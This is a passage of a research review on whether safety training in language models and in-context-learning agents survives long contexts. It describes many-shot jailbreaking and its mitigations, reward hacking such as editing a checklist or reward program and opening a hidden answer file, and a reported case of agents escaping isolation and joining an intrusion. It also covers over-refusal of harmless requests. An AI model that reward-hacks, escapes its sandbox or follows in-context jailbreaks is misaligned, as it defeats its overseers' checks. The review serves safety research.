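Arora and colleagues then compared two versions of a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024. The Base version has had only its original training on text. The Instruct version has also been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

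Three of the tests by Arora and colleagues used yes-or-no questions about personality, and the context contained answers that fitted a machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic character. A fourth used harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, each followed by a compliant answer from a model without safety training. These compliant answers all began with "Here is how," and Arora and colleagues measured the probability that the next answer would begin the same way. They built 50 long prompts for each test and left the last tenth of the context window unused, because many models do worse there.

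The researchers estimated from their fits that the Instruct version had a lower prior on all four kinds of unsafe behaviour, but the posterior on the unsafe task eventually came close to its maximum in both versions. They concluded that post-training had made harmful behaviour less likely at the start but no harder to learn from context.

The fitted values in the paper's appendix show a more complicated pattern. The table gives K, which measures how much the model learns from each example, and the final level, which is the probability a task assigns to its own examples. The personality tests have a range of final levels because the fit covers both the unsafe character and its opposite.

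| Test | K, Base | K, Instruct | Final level, Base | Final level, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

When the posterior is near 1, the model has settled on the unsafe task, and the behaviour occurs at that task's final level. For harmful requests, the final level was less than half as high in the Instruct version, though at 39% it was still far from safe. If the fit is right, post-training limited this behaviour even after a very long context.

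Results on the personality tests changed in the opposite direction. The Base version ended only a little above the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, while the Instruct version adopted the character almost completely. Post-training teaches a model to answer questions consistently, which probably helps it play an unsafe character as much as a safe one. But K fell to between a quarter and a half of its former value, so the Instruct version needed more examples to adopt the character.

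The fits may not cleanly separate the prior from K. Suppose, as before, that the unsafe task gives each example a probability of 0.8 and the safe task gives it 0.4. The two tasks then become equally probable after about 13.3 examples, whether the prior is 0.0001 with K at 1 or 0.01 with K at 0.5. The second curve rises half as steeply, so clean data would distinguish the two, but noisy data could fit either.

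The harmful requests gave the noisiest data. For the Instruct version, the law's error on these requests was about 19% of the average probability, compared with 1.5% to 2.4% on the personality tests. For another model, Gemma 2B, the error on harmful requests was larger than the average probability. The measure is also narrow, because it would not count an answer that complied with different wording.

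So the comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Arora and colleagues draw. The post-trained version could still learn unsafe behaviour from context, and its prior for that behaviour was lower, but other quantities had changed too. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of safety training, because the two versions differ in everything that post-training changed.

Arora and colleagues suggest that post-training may change so little because it uses so little computation compared with the original training. If they are right, a developer who used a much larger share of computation for post-training might get a different result, but models from 2024 can't show whether this would happen.

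### What a change in the prior alone looks like

Steering gives a useful comparison because its effect is simple. Bigelow and colleagues built each steering vector by subtracting a model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set. Adding m times this vector to one layer changes their formula to

log odds of the behaviour = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where a measures how strongly the model responds to steering and the other symbols are as before. The new term doesn't contain N, the number of examples. Steering therefore moves the log odds by the same amount in a short context and in a long one, as a changed prior would. The crossing, where the behaviour becomes more likely than not, moves to

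N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the crossing comes at 36 examples. Steering that subtracts 3 from b delays it to 81. If an intervention left b at −6 but halved γ, so that each example counted half as much, the crossing would come at 144. Lower starting odds would make this delay longer.

The predicted crossings correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. The pattern held for characters that the model was already fairly likely to adopt, and for a task where the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news. The pattern failed when steering was too strong, and steering usually worked in only one or a few layers.

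A researcher could test this by plotting the log odds against N^(1−α), as before, for a model before and after fine-tuning. Two parallel lines would mean that only the prior had changed. A flatter line after fine-tuning would mean that each example shifted the log odds less. The plot would not reveal a lower final level, however, because under the formula a model always answers in character once the odds for that character are high enough. Detecting a lower final level would require something like Arora and colleagues' law, which includes that level as a separate quantity.

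### A thin layer over old abilities

In an earlier paper, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked inside the network. They found that fine-tuning usually left the abilities from the original training in place and added a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. They cite Kotha and colleagues (2023) among other researchers at the time who also claimed that fine-tuning is unlikely to alter a model's capabilities.

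In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a small transformer to count a chosen letter in a string. In one version, nearly all of the original training was on counting a's, and only 0.1% was on counting b's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that often or always had exactly one more b than a. The model could get those strings right by counting the a's as before and adding one.

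The fine-tuned model seemed to do this. It gave wrong answers when asked to count a's, and it failed to count b's when the strings broke the pattern. But a simple linear readout could still recover the number of a's from its internal activity. When fine-tuning used a low learning rate (small weight changes at each step), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a's and impaired its new skill.

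Another test, called reverse fine-tuning, retrained the model on the old task. Even in the version where the old ability had suffered most, the model counted a's perfectly after about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had originally learned to count only b's took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate.

Jain and colleagues repeated this with small language models that write children's stories. The original training included stories with a plot twist, and fine-tuning taught the models to avoid twists. They then trained these models to write twists again, alongside a model that had not been trained on any, and used a classifier to evaluate the results. The table shows the two models from whichever fine-tuning procedure suppressed twists most.

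| Model | Stories with a twist before relearning | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models had the same rate at the start, so testing their behaviour then could not have told them apart. The fine-tuned models relearned faster, as one would expect if fine-tuning had hidden the ability and filtering had kept it from forming. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each may be based on as few as 16 stories. The training loss is firmer evidence for the same conclusion, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

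These experiments restored the abilities by changing the weights. An in-context learner's weights are frozen during use, and a context can't necessarily restore an ability that a few training steps can. The results make it plausible that the unsafe skill is still present for a context to bring out, but they don't show that any context would. They are also evidence against filtering as a complete defence when someone can still train the model, since the model that had never seen a twist eventually caught up.

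### When fine-tuning goes deeper

Jain and colleagues also found conditions in which fine-tuning changed the model more. They built another model by hand so that they could see exactly which letters it used when counting. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, it still attended to the old letter. A higher learning rate changed this, but only when the data didn't allow a shortcut like "count the a's and add one." In the trained models, too, the old count became harder to read from the network's activity only at the higher rate. How much fine-tuning changes a model therefore depends on choices that a developer makes, including whether the new task can be solved by slightly adjusting an old skill. Avoiding an obstacle may often be such a task, because an agent that can already find the shortest route needs only a rule for rejecting it.

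*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of fine-tuning on in-context learning itself, using newer models from the Qwen-3 family. The researchers gave the models up to 49 points from an unknown mathematical function and had them predict its value at another point. They then fine-tuned the models on smooth functions, either with correct answers (SFT) or by reinforcement learning that rewarded predictions close to the correct value. They trained only small matrices added to each layer and left the original weights fixed. Both methods moved the models' predictions towards those of a learner biased towards smooth functions, and there was some evidence that reinforcement learning generalised better.

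A Bayesian would still call this a change in the prior, but here the prior does more than delay a switch between two possible tasks. When many functions pass through the same 49 points, it also determines what the model predicts between them. An agent faces a similar ambiguity after its first rewarded collision. It could conclude that this one shortcut is rewarded, or that obstacles in general don't matter. Fine-tuning might make the first conclusion more likely than the second, and that difference would last until further experience showed which was right. This is an inference from work on numerical prediction, which did not involve safety or agents.

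The clearest case of fine-tuning limiting what a model can learn later comes from theory. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) studied a simplified transformer that predicts a number y from a list of d numbers, x. In each task, y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus noise, and the model must infer the weights from examples in its context. Without examples, its best answer is zero, because positive and negative weights are equally likely.

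They then fine-tuned the model to do one target task without any examples and worked out mathematically what it could still learn. They considered fine-tuning all the attention weights and fine-tuning only the value matrix, which determines what information the model takes from each item in its context. The second method leaves unchanged the weights that determine how the model compares items. They also tested the models on the opposite task, which reverses the sign of every weight in the target task.

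The table gives their results for d = 16, with the errors rescaled so that 0 is the best possible given the noise and 1 is no better than always answering zero. The last two columns are for unlimited examples.

| Training | Target task, no examples | Target task, many examples | Opposite task, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All attention weights, without examples | 0 | 1 | 1 |
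| Value matrix only, without examples | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Value matrix only, with and without examples | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |

After fine-tuning all the attention weights, the model does the target task perfectly with an empty context, and no number of examples can teach it the opposite task. If the target represents safe behaviour and its opposite represents unsafe behaviour, the model can no longer learn the unsafe behaviour from context. But it also fails at the target task when given examples of it, so it has lost its in-context learning altogether.

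Changing only the value matrix gives the result that Arora and colleagues' account would predict. The model starts out good at the target task, and examples of the opposite task override this initial tendency almost completely. Adding examples of the target task to training makes the opposite task slightly harder to learn, raising the error from 0.0025 to 0.01, which is still close to perfect.

The model is linear and far simpler than a real transformer, although Lee, Sohn and Lee report that experiments on synthetic and real data show the same general pattern. Their results suggest a risk in fine-tuning an agent mainly on safe first episodes, when the context is nearly empty. If the agent later resists learning a harmful shortcut, the reason may be that it has lost the ability to learn any route from experience. A test that counted only collisions would not detect this loss, so a developer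 would also have to check how well the agent still learns new, harmless tasks.

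## How does safety training weaken in long-context language models, and is it the same problem?

Most of the evidence that safety training can hold in a short context and fail in a long one comes from language models. Researchers have observed the failure in three situations: when the context contains many examples of a model complying with harmful requests, when it contains no such examples but is very long, and when it contains a harmful aim that becomes clear only if the model connects passages far apart. Only the examples in the first situation give the model evidence for behaving unsafely, though people often describe all three as safety weakening with length.

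### Evidence from examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that harmful answers become more likely along a power-law curve as the context fills with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made harmful answers less likely when the context held few examples, but did not reduce the curve's slope.

If L is the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer, and n is the number of examples, the simplest power law is

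L(n) = C · n^(−α),

where C sets the starting level and α the slope. The harmful answer becomes more likely as L falls. Suppose C is 4 and α is 0.5. L then reaches 1, a probability of about 37%, after 16 examples. Training that doubled C would put this off until 64 examples. Training that halved α would put it off until 256, and if α were zero it would never happen. A higher C delays the behaviour, much as a lower prior does, while a lower α means that the model learns less from each further example.

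Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, adds that harmless in-context learning follows the same kind of curve. This suggests the model learns unsafe compliance the same way it learns any other pattern in its context. Anthropic also reports that fine-tuning a model to refuse such inputs only delayed the effect. Checking and altering the input before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

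### Fine-tuning that changed the slope

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result from fine-tuning. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same post-trained model that Arora and colleagues had compared with its base version, and trained it further on about 4,000 examples. Some were long contexts full of unsafe answers that ended with an appropriate answer from the model. Others were ordinary conversations, and a few were number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from its context, included to preserve that ability.

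They also tested removing the markers in a user's text that show who is speaking. The company that hosts a model can do this so that the user can't pass off text as the model's own earlier answers.

The table shows the share of answers to unmodified inputs that two other language models judged appropriate, before and after the fine-tuning. It gives both figures where the two judges differed.

| Test | Model | No examples | 4 examples | 48 examples |
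|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | Before | 98% | 58% | 3–4% |
| Insulting the user | After | 97–98% | 98% | 97–100% |
| Harmful questions | Before | 92–95% | 93–96% | 54–56% |
| Harmful questions | After | 96–98% | 96–98% | 98% |

On the insults test, the two versions behaved indistinguishably with an empty context. After 48 examples, one insulted the user almost every time and the other almost never did. So, at least among language models, two models can look equally safe at the start and learn very different things from the same context.

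On the insults test, the fine-tuning changed the fitted slope from −0.013, where more examples made insults more likely, to 0.001, which is practically flat. Stripping the markers left that slope at −0.013, though it flattened the curves for harmful questions. Among models that received the stripped input, fine-tuning also raised the starting level in two of the four tests, where level and slope contributed about equally to the improvement. In the other two tests, the starting level hardly moved, so the whole improvement came from the slope.

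On one set of harmful questions, the fine-tuned model still moved towards unsafe answers as the prompt included more examples. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that it would begin to answer unsafely at roughly 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). That is about four times the 8,192-token limit they worked within, so their tests can't show whether the unsafe behaviour returns in longer contexts. Many current models accept much longer inputs.

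The fine-tuned model was as good as before at a harmless task that it could learn only from its context, and it refused fewer harmless requests. But in long ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's answers by more than two to one. By contrast, Lee, Sohn and Lee's simplified model stopped learning from context altogether when they fine-tuned all its attention weights without examples. A likely reason for the difference is that Ackerman and Panickssery trained on full contexts, both harmful and harmless, so their model had to learn which patterns to follow and which to ignore.

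Ackerman and Panickssery think their results differ from those of Anil and colleagues, who found no change in slope, because their own training data included inputs with the markers stripped. Without these, they think, a fine-tuned model would not generalise beyond its training set. They also suspect that a small model resists some of the stripped inputs because it can't make sense of them, which would make the results look better than they should. Nobody has settled the disagreement at the scale of today's largest models.

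They had less success with two other methods. Steering the model's activations either had too little effect or also disrupted harmless in-context learning. When they also trained the model to predict the unsafe answers in its context, the slopes flattened very well, but they dropped this method because the model might have been learning the unsafe behaviour itself.

### Safe and unsafe examples are different evidence

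An agent's history will rarely consist only of unsafe behaviour. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) gave four models contexts that mixed helpful answers to harmless requests with helpful answers to harmful ones, then tested them on 1,404 harmful requests. The two kinds of example had unequal effects in all four models, so the models did not learn only that the assistant complies.

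To measure the effect of the harmless examples, Dai and Patel fitted the formula

log odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1),

where N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of harmless ones. If β₂ is zero, the harmless examples make no difference.

| Model | β₂ | Effect of harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.20 | Less harmful compliance |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.18 | Less harmful compliance |
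| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.01 | None detected |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.03 | Slightly more harmful compliance |

If the logarithms are natural, Gemma's value means that adding 31 harmless examples to a context with none would roughly halve the odds of complying with a harmful request. Safe and unsafe assistants both help with harmless requests, so in the Bayesian account these examples should carry no information about which kind of assistant is responding, and OLMo's result fits that. In Gemma and Llama, the examples seem to have acted as evidence of an assistant that is harmless as well as helpful.

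The effect also depended on the stage of training, which Dai and Patel could test because OLMo's developers released versions from several stages. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.09, so helpfulness with harmless requests spilled over into compliance with harmful ones. After DPO, the spillover was no longer detectable, and it did not return after a final round of reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't show what changed inside the network. But it is a second case where training changed what a model infers from its context, as well as its starting behavior.

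The order of the examples also mattered in the three models that examples could sway. Later examples had more influence than earlier ones, and reordering the same examples changed Gemma's compliance rate by up to 35 percentage points. Exact Bayesian inference that treated the examples as independent would ignore their order. A learner that gives recent evidence more weight could adopt an unsafe behaviour faster than its whole history would justify, and could also abandon it faster.

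GPT-OSS-20B's safety training barely weakened, even with 128 examples in its context. Dai and Patel suspect its developer trained it to resist such contexts, but could not check this.

Llama still picked up patterns from the context when it refused. When the examples shared a neutral opening word, it copied that word in 87% of its refusals. Gemma almost never copied an opening phrase when it refused, but often did when it complied, so its refusals apparently override what else it has learned from the context. Safety training can therefore produce refusals that coexist with in-context learning or refusals that override it, and the refusal rate alone does not distinguish them.

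### Behaviour to continue or evidence to consult

In the experiments so far, the examples and the final request were similar in kind. A few bad examples can also cause emergent misalignment, where a model that has learned one narrow bad behaviour starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether harmful text in the context is enough to cause this.

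One experiment gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview sets of eight pieces of reckless advice, about either finance or extreme sports, with identical wording in two conditions. In one condition, the context presented the advice as the assistant's own behaviour, to be continued. In the other, it presented the advice as documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. Across ten separate sets of advice in each field, the rate of misaligned answers was 30 percentage points higher for finance and 32 points higher for sports when the advice was presented as behaviour to continue. When it was presented as documents, less than 1% of answers were misaligned.

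In a comparison with harmless advice of the same length, harmful advice produced misaligned answers 54% of the time when presented as behaviour to continue, and at most 1.4% of the time when presented as information. The harmless advice had no such effect however it was presented. So the effect needed both the harmful content and the invitation to continue it.

Some models also distinguish between sources. When the context included a request to continue, Gemini followed the pattern in both its own earlier turns and text from a software tool. Grok 4.1 followed its own earlier turns in 19% to 35% of answers but the tool's output in less than 2%. A separate instruction to treat the material as untrusted evidence reduced how often Gemini followed the pattern from 40–56% to zero in all four tests, although Liu and colleagues did not try inputs optimised to defeat the instruction.

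The effect is far from universal, since GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between the two presentations. It also doesn't always grow with the number of examples. On Gemini, the gap for finance was widest at two to eight examples and shrank in longer contexts because the model refused more often. This is the opposite of the power law for direct compliance, so one can't assume that every kind of unsafe behaviour becomes steadily more likely as examples accumulate.

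Whether an agent that learns in context treats that context as behaviour to continue or as information probably depends on how it was trained. An algorithm-distilled agent always treats it as behaviour to continue, so a record of careless actions could make the agent more careless even if those actions earned no reward. An agent trained on reward, like RL² or SCARED, should respond mainly to the reward the actions earned.

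### Length without evidence

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether context length matters when the added text has no bearing on how the model should behave. They gave language-model agents harmful and harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools such as web search and social media, and padded the contexts with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material. In the main tests, the padding was random tokens, which should not change the posterior in the Bayesian account.

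Refusal rates still changed, rising in some models and falling in others. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the context grew. Its rate at 200,000 tokens is about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but half the original rate according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the padding approached the limit of its context window, then rose sharply.

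The agents also became worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. Grok refused fewer harmful tasks in long contexts, but it also became much less able to carry them out, so its lower refusal rate does not mean that it had learned to do harm. Similarly, GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals need not mean that it had become more careful. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some refusals.

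They also observed that some agents refused only after they had begun a harmful task, for instance by running a search. In long contexts, a larger share of refusals came late, especially with Grok. This is more worrying than the averages because an agent that refuses late may already have done some of the harm.

The study covers only four models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, and Hadeliya and colleagues could not rule out that filters run by the companies providing access caused some of the refusals. Still, the pattern partly resembles the decline of Kwon and colleagues' point robot over 100 episodes, when competence and caution also failed together. One difference is that the robot's context window never held more steps than in training, whereas the language models had to read far more text.

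### Harm that the model has to piece together

Sometimes the context contains everything the model needs to recognise a harmful aim, but no single passage states it. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, compared this case with harmful requests stated outright. They tested 15 models on the same 100 harmful aims in both cases and varied the amount of unrelated text around the relevant passages. The table gives the average share of responses that did not fully serve the harmful aim.

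| Harmful aim | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Scattered | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Scattering the aim lowered the average by 45 percentage points before any text was added, a much larger effect than that of length. Adding 64,000 tokens lowered it by another 13 points, compared with 5 points when the aim was explicit, so length did more damage when the harm was already hard to see.

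The models behind these averages differed widely. With 64,000 tokens of added text, GPT-5.2 avoided serving the scattered aim 78% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash only 6%. Qwen3-next-80b-thinking improved from 44% to 60% as the text got longer. Some of that improvement may not reflect better judgement, because the measure counts an incomplete or confused answer as safe.

To test whether the models missed the harm because they couldn't connect the passages, Fu and colleagues scattered harmless aims in the same way. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B worked out 95% to 100% of the harmless aims correctly, but it stayed safe only 40% to 53% of the time when the scattered aims were harmful. These results suggest that the model often helped because it failed to judge the aim, rather than because it failed to find it. The evidence is indirect, since the harmless and harmful aims were different.

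The models were safer when they reasoned more before answering. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B was safe 12% of the time with low reasoning effort and 63% with high effort. In a similar test of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the share of responses in which the model failed to recognise the harm fell from 73% to 13% as effort increased. The weights were the same at every effort level, so these models could already recognise much of the harm but often failed to at low effort.

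Safety training in the weights also helped. Two safety-tuned versions of a smaller reasoning model responded safely 82% and 55% of the time when a harmful aim was scattered through the context, compared with 34% for the original. But they also refused 41% and 36% of harmless requests in a separate test, compared with fewer than 2% for the original. Because the training made the models refuse more of everything, the higher safety rates don't show that they became much better at recognising harm they had to infer.

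Even when the harm is in a single passage, a lot of harmless text around it makes it harder to detect. *LongGuard* (2026) examines guardrail models, which screen text for other systems. They detected 48% of unsafe inputs when they read the full text and 70% when they read only the unsafe passage. When the input was cut to the same length but contained random surrounding text instead, detection fell to 24%, so shortening the input helps only if the harmful part stays in.

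In all of these cases, the model has a rule against serving harmful aims but fails to detect that the rule applies. This is not learning in the sense of the earlier sections, because nothing in the context indicates that unsafe behaviour is normal or rewarded.

### How far the comparison with a control agent holds

Researchers choose how many unsafe examples a language model reads, but an agent in DarkRoom gathers its own evidence, so its history contains a collision only after it has collided. The language-model curves show what happens once the evidence is in context. They don't show how long a cautious agent would take to gather it. The comparison is closer when someone else fills the agent's context in advance, as Laskin and colleagues did.

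The examples also carry no rewards, so they show that an assistant complied but not whether the result was good. In an agent's history, every action comes with a score. An agent might therefore learn more from one rewarded collision than from dozens of unscored examples, and it might stop colliding after an unrewarded one. Fang and Rajan's model behaved almost optimally in a grid after encountering the reward once. We therefore can't use the slope of a language model's curve to predict how fast an agent would adopt an unsafe shortcut. Experiments in which language models learn from their own rewards are closer to the agent's situation.

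A cost signal matters most when harm is scattered. A language model has to infer from the text alone whether an aim is harmful. SCARED and Safe AD observe costs, so they don't have to piece together the harm that the signal records. They would have the same problem as the language model with harm that the signal omits, such as two moves that are safe separately but dangerous together.

Control agents normally train on long contexts, and if a developer uses penalties in training, they apply while the context fills. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that language models train mostly on shorter sequences, which may be why very long inputs cause trouble. Ackerman and Panickssery's results fit this explanation, since their model resisted unsafe examples after training on contexts full of them. So the risk for an agent like SCARED may be lower than the failures of ordinary safety training in language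 models suggest, at least up to the length of its training sequences. Those failures are a better guide to the risk for an agent that a developer fine-tunes only on short, safe episodes.

It also matters whether the model learned the unsafe behaviour before it was suppressed. A language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about harmful activities before its safety training begins, so examples in the context may only have to bring back what it has already learned. Agents vary in this respect. Safe AD trains on histories that include costly episodes, and a distilled agent that a developer later fine-tunes for safety would have learned the unsafe behaviour first, like a language model. An agent whose histories contained no unsafe behaviour would have to construct it from other skills. SCARED is in between, because it tries harmful actions early in training but is penalised before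 they can become a settled policy.

Of the three effects, only the influence of examples should carry over to control agents as a form of learning. It should be strongest in a distilled agent that learned the unsafe behaviour from its training histories, was then safety fine-tuned on short contexts, and now reads a history that someone else can write. For that agent, ordinary safety training would probably delay the behaviour rather than remove it, while training on long unsafe histories that end in safe actions might also flatten the curve of unsafe behaviour against the number of examples. The effect of length probably carries over too, but as a general loss of competence, so it is weak evidence about which policies rewards could teach. Scattered harm should matter mainly where the cost signal is missing or incomplete. These are predictions, because nobody has measured any of these curves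 in a safety-trained control agent.

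## Can a safe start keep an agent from discovering unsafe behaviour?

A control agent has to gather its own evidence. If it starts out cautious and never takes an action, it never finds out how much reward the action brings, so nothing corrects its low estimate of that action. Economists call this incomplete learning. It protects the agent's initial caution, which has no such protection when someone else writes the context. How long the protection lasts depends on how often the agent tries something new, whose experience it can read, and how much reward safe behaviour brings.

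### An action never tried is never seen to pay

Michael Rothschild described the effect in 1974, in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing*. In a bandit problem, a player chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts and learns about an arm only by pulling it. Rothschild's player is a shop that chooses between two prices without knowing how many customers would buy at each. He showed that even a shop that experiments optimally may settle on the worse price forever. A run of bad luck at the better price can make further trials seem like a waste of money, so the shop stops charging that price and never learns that it was better.

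The same reasoning applies to an unsafe shortcut. Suppose an agent knows that the safe route earns 8 per episode. The shortcut earns either 10 every time or nothing, and the agent gives the first possibility a probability of p. If N episodes remain, one trial of the shortcut earns 10p on average. After the trial the agent knows which route is better, so each later episode is worth 8 + 2p on average. Trying the shortcut is worthwhile if

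10p + (N − 1)(8 + 2p) > 8N, which simplifies to p > 4/(N + 4).

The threshold is about 7% with 50 episodes left and about 0.4% with 1,000 left. An ideal agent that starts below the threshold never tries the shortcut, because the threshold only rises as episodes run out. Safety training that lowered p from 10% to 1% would therefore keep an agent with 50 episodes on the safe route permanently, but an agent with 1,000 episodes would still try the shortcut.

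Incomplete learning preserves any established habit, safe or unsafe. An agent that started by taking the shortcut and had one unlucky experience of the safe route could keep taking the shortcut for the same reason.

Real networks choose actions with some randomness, so an unsafe action usually still has a small probability. If that probability is q in each episode, the chance that the agent tries the action at least once in n episodes is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

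| Episodes | Tried with probability 0.001 per episode | Tried with probability 0.0001 per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

A safety test of 50 episodes would miss the first of these behaviours 95% of the time, although an agent in use for 1,000 episodes would probably show it. The table also shows that an agent gathering its own evidence waits ten times longer when the action is ten times rarer. By contrast, when someone else supplies the examples and each one doubles the odds, a prior ten times lower adds only three or four examples.

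What the agent does after its first unsafe attempt depends on how it learns. Fang and Rajan's grid agent behaved almost optimally after one reward, so a single success could be enough for an agent to learn the unsafe behaviour. If the unsafe action is rewarded only half the time, discovering the reward takes about twice as long. A safe start protects best against behaviour that needs several unusual steps. If two steps each have a probability of 0.001 and must occur in the same episode, the agent has about a 0.1% chance of taking both within 1,000 episodes.

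### What shortens the wait

These figures assume an agent that learns alone and doesn't deliberately explore. Many in-context learners do, because their training rewarded exploration or because they imitate a teacher that explores. Kwon and colleagues' teacher, for example, always tries a new move when it has its full budget. Such an agent seeks out cells it has never entered.

Researchers are training language models to explore in the same way. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* gives a model three attempts at each task and rewards the number that succeed, which favours early exploration, as in RL². After this training, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, matched GPT-5.2 on two kinds of game it had not trained on, and larger models gained more. The reward records only success or failure, partly to prevent reward hacking, so it doesn't measure harm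 done on the way to a success. If the skill carries over to tasks with unsafe shortcuts, a model trained this way should find those shortcuts sooner.

Shared memory has a similar effect. If 20 agents run separately for 50 episodes each, each agent has a 5% chance of trying the action in the example. If they can read one another's records, there is a 63% chance that at least one tries it and the rest learn the result. With 1,200 agents, that chance is about 70% after a single episode each.

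Developers may not know that their agents share a memory. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI placed roughly 1,200 agents in isolated computing environments for a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents found a package registry that all of them could reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case shows that agents can lose their isolation without anyone intending it, but it doesn't prove that one agent's discovery spread to the others. Brennan and colleagues caution that these observations don't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

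A record from another agent that shows the unsafe action earning a reward can remove the wait altogether.

### When honest work scores badly

The shortcut example also assumed that the safe route earns a high reward. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) studied what language models do when it doesn't. They looked for in-context reward hacking, in which a model with fixed weights learns from experience in its context to find and use a flaw in its reward signal.

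The experiments used five tasks designed by Denison and colleagues, ranging from flattering the user to editing the program that computes the reward. In the most widely tested task, the model earns a high reward only if it edits a checklist so that unfinished research work looks finished. After each low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to improve, and tried again with its earlier attempts, rewards and reflections in context. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, all from 2024 and long since surpassed by newer models.

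In 10,000 separate attempts without reflection, GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist. With reflection, it did so in 2% of 512 runs. GPT-4o edited the checklist 0.2% of the time without reflection. With reflection, the highest rate among the three larger models was 97%.

Extra attempts alone can't explain GPT-4o-mini's result. Zero successes in 10,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, and at that rate ten independent attempts would produce a success only 0.3% of the time. The failed attempts must have changed what the model tried next. A low score is evidence that the present approach isn't working, though not that cheating would work, and a model instructed to improve then looks for another approach. In these runs, the safe start stopped preventing unsafe behaviour because safe behaviour scored so low.

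The design gave the models a strong incentive to cheat, since no honest strategy earned a high reward. Even so, neither GPT-4o-mini nor GPT-4o edited its own reward program through reflection alone. GPT-4o-mini did so only after McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned it on high-scoring attempts at the earlier tasks. The fine-tuned model occasionally edited the program in two of three repetitions when those attempts came from runs with reflection, but never when they came from single attempts. If developers train on an agent's highest-scoring episodes, a hack that the agent found in context can end up in the weights.

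In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on games that an honest player can win. They placed each game beside a simulated file system containing deliberate shortcuts, such as a hidden file with the answer. The software records every time a model opens the file, so nobody has to judge whether it cheated.

In one experiment, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 runs of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and kept their memory of earlier games within a run. The first hack, opening a file, often came only after several games, including wins and losses. Once a model had opened the file, it almost certainly did so again. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never opened it in this setting.

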